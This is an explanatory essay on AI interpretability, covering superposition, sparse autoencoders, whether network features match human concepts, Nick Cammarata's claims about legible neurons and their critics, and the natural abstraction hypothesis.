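# Should the internal features of AI models match human concepts?

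## Features, concepts and what a match between them would be

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it gets from the layer below. Training automatically adjusts the millions or billions of parameters in this arithmetic until the outputs are right. An engineer who can read every parameter may still not know why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain such networks by examining their internal workings.

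Many researchers in the field hope that networks contain internal units that stand for things people have words for, like dogs or the Korean language. Some train networks so that their units match human concepts. Others argue that networks use concepts people lack, and that a forced match would mislead anyone who relied on it. To judge between these views, we need to know what kind of thing the units are and what would count as a match.

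### Activations, neurons and directions

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called its activation. Each position in the list is a neuron. Researchers mostly think of a list of 512 numbers as a point in a 512-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. A direction is any arrow in this space, whether or not it runs along an axis. The dot product measures how strongly an activation points along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results.

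*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire for only one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons do behave like this, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

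Directions often do better. In early language models that turned words into lists of numbers, taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen", which suggests that one direction carried gender and another royalty. Elhage and colleagues generalise this into a picture of the whole activation as a weighted sum,

x = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where each W is a fixed direction and each weight gives the strength with which one item of information is present. The format suits the machinery, since a neuron in the next layer computes a dot product anyway and can pick out such a direction in a single step.

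These items are usually called "features", but researchers use the word inconsistently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises its use for both a component inside the model and a property of the input, so that "the curve feature" may mean a neuron or a curve. Even among internal components, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and nodes in larger circuits as competing candidates.

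A more consequential choice is whether a feature has to be intelligible to humans. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), at one point uses "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Elhage and colleagues considered a definition of that kind but rejected it, because a protein-folding model might detect a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands, and they thought this should still count as a feature. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. Their objection matters here because whether people can understand every feature ought to be a question of fact, and under the definition they rejected it would be true by definition. It is better to define a feature as a unit of information inside a network, usually a neuron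 or a direction, whether or not anybody can name it.

### Superposition

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea by fitting three colours into two dimensions. One way is to draw red, green and blue as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. An activation for pure red then reads 1 along the red arrow and −0.5 along each of the others. Many networks set negative numbers to zero between layers (an operation called ReLU), which removes the two false readings and leaves only red. Two neurons now hold three features, and neither neuron represents a single colour. If red points straight up, for example, the vertical neuron reads 1 for red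 and −0.5 for both green and blue.

Overlap causes errors when features occur together. When red and green are both present, each reads only 0.5, and all three colors at full strength cancel out, giving the same result as a blank input. Overlap is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

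A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. So a layer with a few thousand neurons could in principle represent far more features than it has neurons, provided that only a few are active at once. This is called superposition, and it is not settled whether large language models do it. Barez and colleagues class it as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, can arise in other ways.

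### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, nobody will find them by inspecting neurons one at a time. The standard tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave it the form that most later work builds on. It rewrites each activation x as

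x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction of length 1 from a large learned dictionary, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature for the input in question. An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying the activation by a table of learned weights, adding a constant and setting anything negative to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions in those proportions. The part of the activation that the sum fails to reproduce is the residual.

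Training minimises a loss with two terms,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

in which x̂ is the reconstruction. The reconstruction term penalises the SAE for getting the activation wrong. The sparsity term penalises it for using many features, or strong ones, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. It would be more natural to count the active features than to add up their strengths, but a count changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The fixed length of the directions closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could shrink all its strengths and stretch its directions to compensate, lowering the penalty without becoming any sparser.

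The sparsity term is needed because, with more directions than neurons, there are infinitely many ways to write any activation as a sum, and reconstruction alone doesn't favor one over another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition helps a network only when its features are sparse, so a dictionary that rebuilds each activation from a few entries is a reasonable guess at the features the network has. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, an SAE trained on 8 billion activations decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

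The SAE's loss does not refer to human concepts. The SAE learns numbered directions, and a person or a language model later describes each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient way of describing them afterwards. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that a dictionary with many intelligible features may also contain many unintelligible ones, and criticizes the habit of presenting the most successful features without saying what share of the dictionary they make up.

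### Concepts that people have and concepts that machines have

A feature is a piece of a network. A concept is a unit of meaning, and the same one may occur in a person, a network or both. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that must help with some task and contain nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, someone who understands what a beak is can use the concept to identify birds and teach it to someone else, who will then do the same.

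A human concept is one that a person can recognise and apply, so which concepts qualify depends on the person. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) observe in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that "intraepithelial" means something to a pathologist and nothing to most patients. A demand that features match human concepts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose concepts they should match.

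A machine concept is one that a network computes with. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) uses a very liberal definition, under which any property of an input is a machine concept if some function of the machine determines its value. This includes "the machine refuses to answer", which anyone can understand, as well as "neuron 1383 fires".

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, represents human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M. This gives three regions: concepts that both have (M∩H), concepts that only people have (H−M), and concepts that only machines have (M−H). A favourite candidate for the machine-only region is whatever led the Go program AlphaGo to play move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished the commentators and helped AlphaGo win the game. Kim's 2022 keynote at the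 machine-learning conference ICLR, *Beyond interpretability*, called for a language in which people could learn from AI, and later papers with co-authors continue to use the picture of overlapping sets.

The picture is useful if its borders aren't taken too literally. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would differ between people and machines on careful inspection. A network's notion of sentiment may match ours on ordinary film reviews but differ on sarcastic ones. Whether it belongs in the overlap then depends on how much agreement, and what kind, one requires.

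### Three senses of a match

Researchers have at least three kinds of agreement in mind, and they do not always say which.

**By name.** Each of a set of features corresponds to one human concept with a label. Marconato and colleagues describe this as the transfer of names: a person attaches a word to a feature, and the word keeps its meaning. Their test imagines a set of knobs, one for each human concept, and a display of the network's features. A feature matches a concept if it passes two conditions. With that concept's knob held still, turning any of the others must leave the feature where it was on average, apart from unrelated noise. And turning the concept's own knob steadily up must push the feature steadily in one direction. In symbols, the feature is

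M = μ(G, N),

where G is a single human concept, N is independent noise and μ rises or falls with G throughout, on average over the noise. A "red" feature that also shifts with the shape of the object fails the first condition. One that depends on colour alone, but in some scrambled order, fails the second, since nobody could tell from its value what colour they were looking at.

Features and concepts can match by similarity, meaning that things people judge alike lie close together in the network's activation space. Researchers often collect the human judgements with an odd-one-out task. In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), the choices are a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, while most vision models pick the cat because of things like background colour and texture. Researchers then compare the human judgements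 with distances between activations, without labelling any features. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) points out that the best-known such comparison, representational similarity analysis, keeps the distances between pairs of items but discards the identity of the axes. Rotating the whole activation space therefore changes every neuron's behaviour but leaves the score the same.

People nest fine categories inside coarse ones, such as golden retrievers within dogs and dogs within animals. A network matches this hierarchy if its activations are nested the same way, with those for animals closer to one another than to those for vegetables. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that vision models capture the similarity between closely related things, such as dog breeds, but are much less systematic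 about things like dogs and fish, which look different but are both animals. In one model, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of shared texture, colour or background.

An invented example shows how these can differ. People rate similarity from 0 to 1, giving dog and fish 0.5 and lettuce 0 with either animal. Three networks have three neurons each, and similarity inside a network is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

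- Network A: dog (1, 0, 0), fish (0, 1, 0), lettuce (0, 0, 1)
- Network B: dog (1, 1, 0), fish (1, 0, 1), lettuce (1, −1, −1)
- Network C: dog (1, −1, −1), fish (1, 0, 1), lettuce (1, 1, 0)

| Pair | People | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog and lettuce | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish and lettuce | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Network A matches perfectly by name, with one neuron for each thing, but it fails on similarity because a fish is no closer to a dog than to a lettuce. Network B reproduces the human ratings exactly and keeps the animals together, but none of its neurons can take any of the three labels. Its first neuron fires equally for everything, and the other two each rise for one animal and fall for lettuce. B does have a dog feature, because the direction (1, 2, −1) gives 3 for the dog and 0 for both fish and lettuce. However, an inspector would need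 to know which direction to check, and the table of similarities doesn't show that.

Network C puts the fish with the lettuce. If C were given ten breeds of dog instead of one and arranged the breeds among themselves as people would, with everything else unchanged, it would get 55 of the 66 pairs among the twelve items right. It would be wrong only on the ten pairs of a breed with the fish and the one pair of the fish with the lettuce. Its average over pairs would look respectable, even though C has no category of animals. A similarity score can therefore hide a broken hierarchy if most of the test items are closely related.

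The three senses can also go together. If A gains a fourth neuron that fires at strength 1 for any animal, the cosine between dog and fish becomes 0.5, while the cosine of each with lettuce stays at 0. But this works because someone chose "animal" as a feature. Whether real networks that are closer to human similarity judgements also have more intelligible features is an empirical question. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had investigated this link before.

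### Finding human concepts and imposing them

Evidence that trained networks contain human concepts does not automatically support the proposal that engineers should train networks to have them. If the concepts are already there, extra training may be pointless. If they are absent, the training may be worthwhile, or it may push the network to work in a way that does not suit it.

The methods likewise either look for matches in an existing model or impose them. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) locates directions for a number of concepts in an existing model and compares them with a human-made map of how those concepts relate. It finds that the directions for sub-concepts of fruit, or of motor vehicle, are more similar than those for unrelated concepts. This is a match by hierarchy that the model wasn't trained to produce. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that their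 vision models captured the hierarchy poorly, so they trained the models to match it. The main example of imposing matches by name is the concept bottleneck, a layer of labelled concepts that the network's prediction has to pass through.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly find features rather than impose them. Their sparsity term encourages only a few features to be active for each input but doesn't specify what those features mean, whereas a concept bottleneck fixes the meanings in advance.

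The case for imposing human concepts on AI models starts from communication. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. A young child who thinks that the taller glass holds more juice will have trouble agreeing with an adult on a fair division, even if both want to be fair. They cite a classifier whose concept of "wolf" was actually the snow in the background of wolf pictures. If a network's features matched the concepts that people attach to words, an auditor could see what a decision depended on, and an operator could correct a mistaken concept and see the decision change. The network might also work better. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that their retrained models usually learned new categories more accurately from a single example and performed better on unfamiliar images.

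Opponents point to the concepts that, in Kim's picture, only machines have. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games, and found ideas that four top grandmasters could learn from. They complain that interpretability has tried to "shoehorn" everything machines know into the overlap with human knowledge. On this view, a network held to human concepts either loses what it knows beyond them or keeps that knowledge in places the labels don't cover. Familiar labels also appeal to researchers, who Hewitt and colleagues warn are disposed to see human-like concepts in networks. Hewitt and colleagues would rather coin new words for what is there than reuse old ones. For safety, Barez and colleagues note that methods that discover features may work better than methods that need a list of concepts beforehand when the main worry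 is a failure nobody has foreseen.

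## Whether a network has separate features to match

Matching features to concepts by name requires a list of features, which assumes that a network's computation comes in units. It involves four assumptions: that features are directions in activation space, that each feature has one meaning, that the list describes the whole computation, and that only one list is correct. Any of these can be false even if the others are true. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that much work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) relied on assumptions of this kind without stating them, and that researchers often mistook evidence for one as evidence for the rest. Smith dealt mainly with the first three and mentioned the last only briefly.

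Whether a network has separate features matters most for a safety strategy that Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which is to go through all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. This works only if the list is complete and people can understand every feature on it.

### Features as directions

Smith separates a weak form of this assumption from a strong one. In the weak form, networks represent some things as directions, and Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for this. In the strong form, they represent everything this way, and whatever isn't a direction is noise. Researchers can keep finding directions for years without showing that the strong form is true, because their methods look for directions.

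The best-known counterexample comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024), which found that language models arrange the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and do the same with the months. Suppose Monday sits at angle 0 and each following day is a seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees, further on. Along the direction that points to Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62, and Wednesday and Saturday both have −0.22. No single direction keeps all seven days apart and in their cyclical order. In the full plane, adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees. To test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used the circle to work out which day comes a given number of days after another, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to a different point on the circle, and the models' answers shifted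 to match.

This is a mild problem for matching by name, because the day of the week is a human concept and an inspector who knows to look for a plane can find it. The assumption still holds if features may have several dimensions, although Smith warns that redefining "feature" after each counterexample makes the hypothesis hard to test. An SAE could also represent the circle with seven separate directions, one per day. Every label would be right, but the labels would not show how the model does its arithmetic.

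A failed search for a concept's direction is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the network may store the concept in another format or may use directions that mean nothing to people. Existing methods can hardly distinguish these two cases, since researchers usually count a direction as a success only when somebody can interpret it.

### One meaning for each feature

A network could consist entirely of directions and still be unintelligible. Smith gives the example of a procedure that repeats a step several times. It needs a counter to track the repetitions, and this counter has a definite function but doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so they would probably mislabel the counter or discard it as meaningless.

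It is hard to define "one meaning" even for things that have everyday names. It isn't obvious whether "dog" is a simple concept or a bundle of breeds, or whether a network with separate features for dogs and greyhounds has one too many. A feature's apparent meaning can also depend on context. When Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses, several SAE features seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural. But across the whole dataset, the inputs that most strongly activated those features suggested something more specific. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning lies in how the network uses it, which may differ between contexts.

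SAEs introduce another difficulty, called absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) examined SAE features that each appeared to detect words starting with a given letter. The S feature did not activate on some words that start with S, such as "short", because a feature for that specific word represented its first letter instead.

The SAE's training loss explains why this happens. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + w, where s and w are perpendicular directions of length 1, s for the initial letter and w for the word itself. Using both features at strength 1 gives a sparsity penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. The SAE can instead tilt the word feature's direction until it points along s + w. That feature alone, at strength √2, then reproduces the activation just as well, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The letter feature can now stay off for "short", an exception that its label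 doesn't indicate.

So absorption is evidence against the SAE's list of features, but much weaker evidence that the network lacks separate features. In this example, the direction s is perfectly regular, and the SAE describes it irregularly because its training objective favored that description.

### A list of the whole computation

An SAE reproduces an activation only approximately, leaving a residual. Researchers can test how much the residual matters by replacing the real activation with the SAE's version and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a language model's ability to predict text to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact across layers would require inserting several SAEs, which could make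 the predictions even worse.

Bushnaq thinks many people missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. A language model's loss measures how far off its predictions are, and each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE might capture only half of the features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by a fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting a given model's loss into computing power. The estimate is also for SAEs from 2024.

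Better SAEs might shrink the residual, but even a perfect reconstruction would not answer Smith's objection that a network may represent something without having a feature for it. The argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose essay *Styles of Mental Representation* distinguishes explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for it, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a sum of money. It represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it had the information, but no part of it stands for that information.

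Dennett argues that some knowledge must be tacit because otherwise there would be a regress. A chess player might decide how to move a knight by consulting a rule stored in memory, but the player also has to know how to apply the rule. If that took another stored rule, the second rule would need a third, and so on. At some point, there has to be machinery that does the right thing without consulting a rule. Similarly, saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how the feature works. It may simply detect Arabic letters, or it may respond to grammar. Smith later judged that this regress had probably always ruled out the strongest version of the view, in which a network understands a concept by switching on a feature for it.

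The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found that the first led to better positions. Researchers can read some of its judgement from the network that evaluates positions, but the reason for this choice exists only in the search as a whole. A goal might also exist only in a system as a whole. A bacterium has many separate behaviours that together favour its survival and reproduction, but no part of it represents that aim. If an AI model pursued a goal in this way, someone who inspected each of its features would find no sign of it.

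These cases show that tacit representation is possible, but not how common it is in language models. AlphaZero's search is an ordinary program that runs around the network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of that kind inside a language model's parameters. How much tacit representation matters also depends on the inspector's goal. Ruling out all worrying features takes a complete list of features, but finding one doesn't. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year and towards specific safety problems, with empirical measures of progress. Work of that sort can be done with an incomplete list.

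### One correct list

Even a complete list of intelligible directions may not be the only one possible. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour (red, blue or green) to one for the shape (circle, triangle or square). The network can be described with these six features or equally with nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both lists consist of directions with clear meanings, and both reproduce every activation exactly. The six-feature list is closer to how the network works. But as with "short", the SAE's loss is lower for the nine-feature list, because one feature at strength 1.41 incurs a smaller penalty than two at strength 1.

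An SAE with a large enough dictionary could end up with a separate feature for every input. Smith compares this to a Borges story about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who gives each number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

Real SAEs show signs of this. Bricken and colleagues had already found that features split into finer ones when they enlarged the dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes and found two kinds of new feature in the larger ones. Some carried information that the smaller SAEs had missed, and others were more specialised versions of features the smaller SAEs already had. They also trained an SAE on the directions that another SAE had learned, and it broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous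 person", so the features in the large SAEs were not basic units either.

The list of features depends on the random numbers from which training starts, as well as the dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only those numbers and kept the model, data and dictionary size fixed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, had only about 30% of them in common. The overlap depended on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the definitive set that the model uses.

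This doesn't prove that there is no definitive set, since SAE training might just be bad at finding it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat this as a statistical question of identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence could single out one answer even in principle. They suspect that a lack of identifiability helps explain why interpretability findings vary so much and often fail to generalise, and why several methods yield plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. They propose reporting an explanation as an estimate with a margin of uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. If features are matched to concepts by name, two auditors could correctly label two different lists of features for the same model, then disagree about which concepts the model has.

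### Cammarata's case for neurons

Absorption, splitting and disagreement between random seeds are problems with SAEs. If a network's own neurons were interpretable, researchers could study them directly, without training a second network or choosing a dictionary size. Most of the field gave up on neurons years ago because so many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that this was a mistake and that he was partly responsible for it. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), the paper that introduced superposition to many in the field.

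His essay returns to the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), Cammarata examined the images that activate the neuron and its connections to other neurons, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and rising flames or jets of water also activate it, and rounded shapes suppress it. The Chinese journalist Gao (2026) explains the earlier error in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Researchers used to generate an artificial image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set contained many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in these images, and the neuron seemed to detect animals.

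Cammarata also withdraws the main example in *Zoom In*, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be stored across several dog neurons. *Zoom In* assumed that later neurons would read the car feature back out of the combination, but he now reports that nothing does. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and to his knowledge nobody has published a second. Gao adds that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which applies to cars as well as dogs.

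The essay reports that 99–100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret after Cammarata changed the network's architecture and retrained it, keeping the model size and training data the same. Researchers had once found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer. DeepTech identifies the new architecture as ConvNeXt, a more modern design with connections that let information bypass layers. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. This suggests that legibility depends heavily on design, and that improvements made for other reasons have increased it.

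Some neurons respond to odd collections of things, which Cammarata attributes to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins with one pattern and spreads to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

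If a network is short of neurons, superposition predicts that unrelated features should end up sharing a neuron, while Cammarata's account predicts that each neuron should cover a broader range of related things. He trained versions of his modified network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a small version had a single neuron for cars where larger ones had neurons for specific kinds of car. He also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Gao reports that all ten were legible. One "curves and rings" neuron had replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

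The second experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. Overlap is useful only when features are sparse, and curves appear in most photographs, so we would expect little overlap in a layer that detects curves.

For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he can't yet explain 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. DeepTech points out that the two results aren't directly comparable because the models, tools and standards differed.

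Cammarata himself advises against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The Titanic neuron also seemed to have some unrelated functions, but often it was predicting the word "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it covered only the preceding text. Cammarata gives a figure mainly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

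A better check is whether a neuron's description can be used to predict which new texts will activate it. In a test that DeepTech describes, one AI agent wrote a description of a neuron. Another agent, which had no access to the neuron, used the description to write texts that should activate it and similar texts that should not. The researchers chose 200 neurons at random. For the descriptions they could evaluate this way, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the texts meant not to. The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but they also miss a good deal.

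### What critics and later studies found

The essay drew attention well beyond the field. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

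In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these sub-networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the rest.

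The paper is more cautious than the essay. It states that some neurons really are polysemantic, and also that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, which was Smith's point about dogs and greyhounds.

All the sparsity figures in that paper come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the larger models have many more neurons, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of conventional models, though only 1.4-fold in one. The post also argues that the 92.2% figure overstates the model's sparsity because it leaves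 out a sub-network that is always on. With that included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the companion paper's rule.

This doesn't change the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately, but it does affect how useful the estimate is. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a nearly faithful account of how the model predicted one token would still involve 286,000 labels.

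Two other studies suggest that a network could have both meaningful neurons and superposition. A language model passes a running total, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Neurons read from this total and add their output to it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need to compress information, but not in the neurons. She argues that if features overlapped everywhere, they would interfere with one another too much, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but interpreting the residual stream would still require something like an SAE, with the problems SAEs bring.

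Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include John, but the neuron is quite coherent when judged by its output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

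Together, these studies make it much more plausible that neurons have coherent jobs than it seemed in 2023. They give less support to the assumption Hilton objects to, that a list of those jobs describes the whole computation. The studies with named models used ones whose parameters are public. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects some of the work to carry over to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders can't check because those architectures are secret.

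### Legible neurons and human concepts

A neuron is legible if a short description predicts when it will be active. Such a neuron often matches a concept people can recognise and apply. Anyone can see the V shape once somebody has pointed it out, and can then look for it in new pictures. But hardly anyone would have listed "outward-opening V" as a concept for a network that recognises cats and cars, and the obvious labels, "cat" and "car", were wrong. People may be able to describe most of a network's neurons and still not find neurons for most of the concepts they care about.

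The "iy" neuron is a harder case. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense, so the collection isn't arbitrary, but nobody has a concept that covers only those letters and that phrase. The neuron also fails Marconato and colleagues' test for a match by name, which requires that no other concept affect the feature. Its activation rises when the text turns to doing it yourself, even if the letters "iy" remain absent. Cammarata argues that why things share a neuron matters more than whether they count as one thing. That view is reasonable for someone who wants to understand the network, but someone who wants to rely on the label needs to know what else activates the neuron.

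The tests of neuron descriptions also required less than "recognise and apply", and language models made the predictions. Tigges and colleagues report that a model given a neuron's description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. If a neuron is active in one passage out of a hundred, and the model is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, then out of 10,000 passages it would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 495 that don't. Fewer than one in six of the passages it picked would activate the neuron. A description can therefore do well on the test and still be too broad for predicting when the neuron will be active in ordinary use.

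## Whether networks arrive at human concepts unaided

Whether it is worth imposing human concepts on networks depends partly on whether networks learn them anyway. Language models are a poor test because they learn from human text, which they could hardly predict without picking up many of the distinctions people draw. Programs that learn without human examples, such as the chess program AlphaZero, are a better test. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* treats the question as open, but quotes a 2021 study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues. They looked for a broad range of human chess concepts inside the network and found that it acquired them during training, although it had never seen a human game.

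### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has the most developed account of why networks might generally arrive at human concepts unaided. He defines an abstraction as a short summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest. Wentworth (2021) makes three claims in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first is that almost everything about a system that affects distant things fits into such a summary. The second is that human concepts are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide variety of other minds, including neural networks, will learn roughly the same ones.

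His main reason for thinking that the world abstracts well is chaos. When balls bounce around in a box, any small uncertainty about one ball's position grows with each collision, until an observer knows nothing about the individual positions. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, and physicists use these quantities to describe a gas. Solid objects can be summarized just as simply. A gear consists of countless jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is all you need to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

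Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) explain in *Natural Abstractions* how different minds could arrive at the same concepts. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair on the cat moves, because noise drowns out the effects of those movements long before they reach the mouse. A dog chasing the cat or a robot trying not to run it over would need the same information, even though their goals are quite different.

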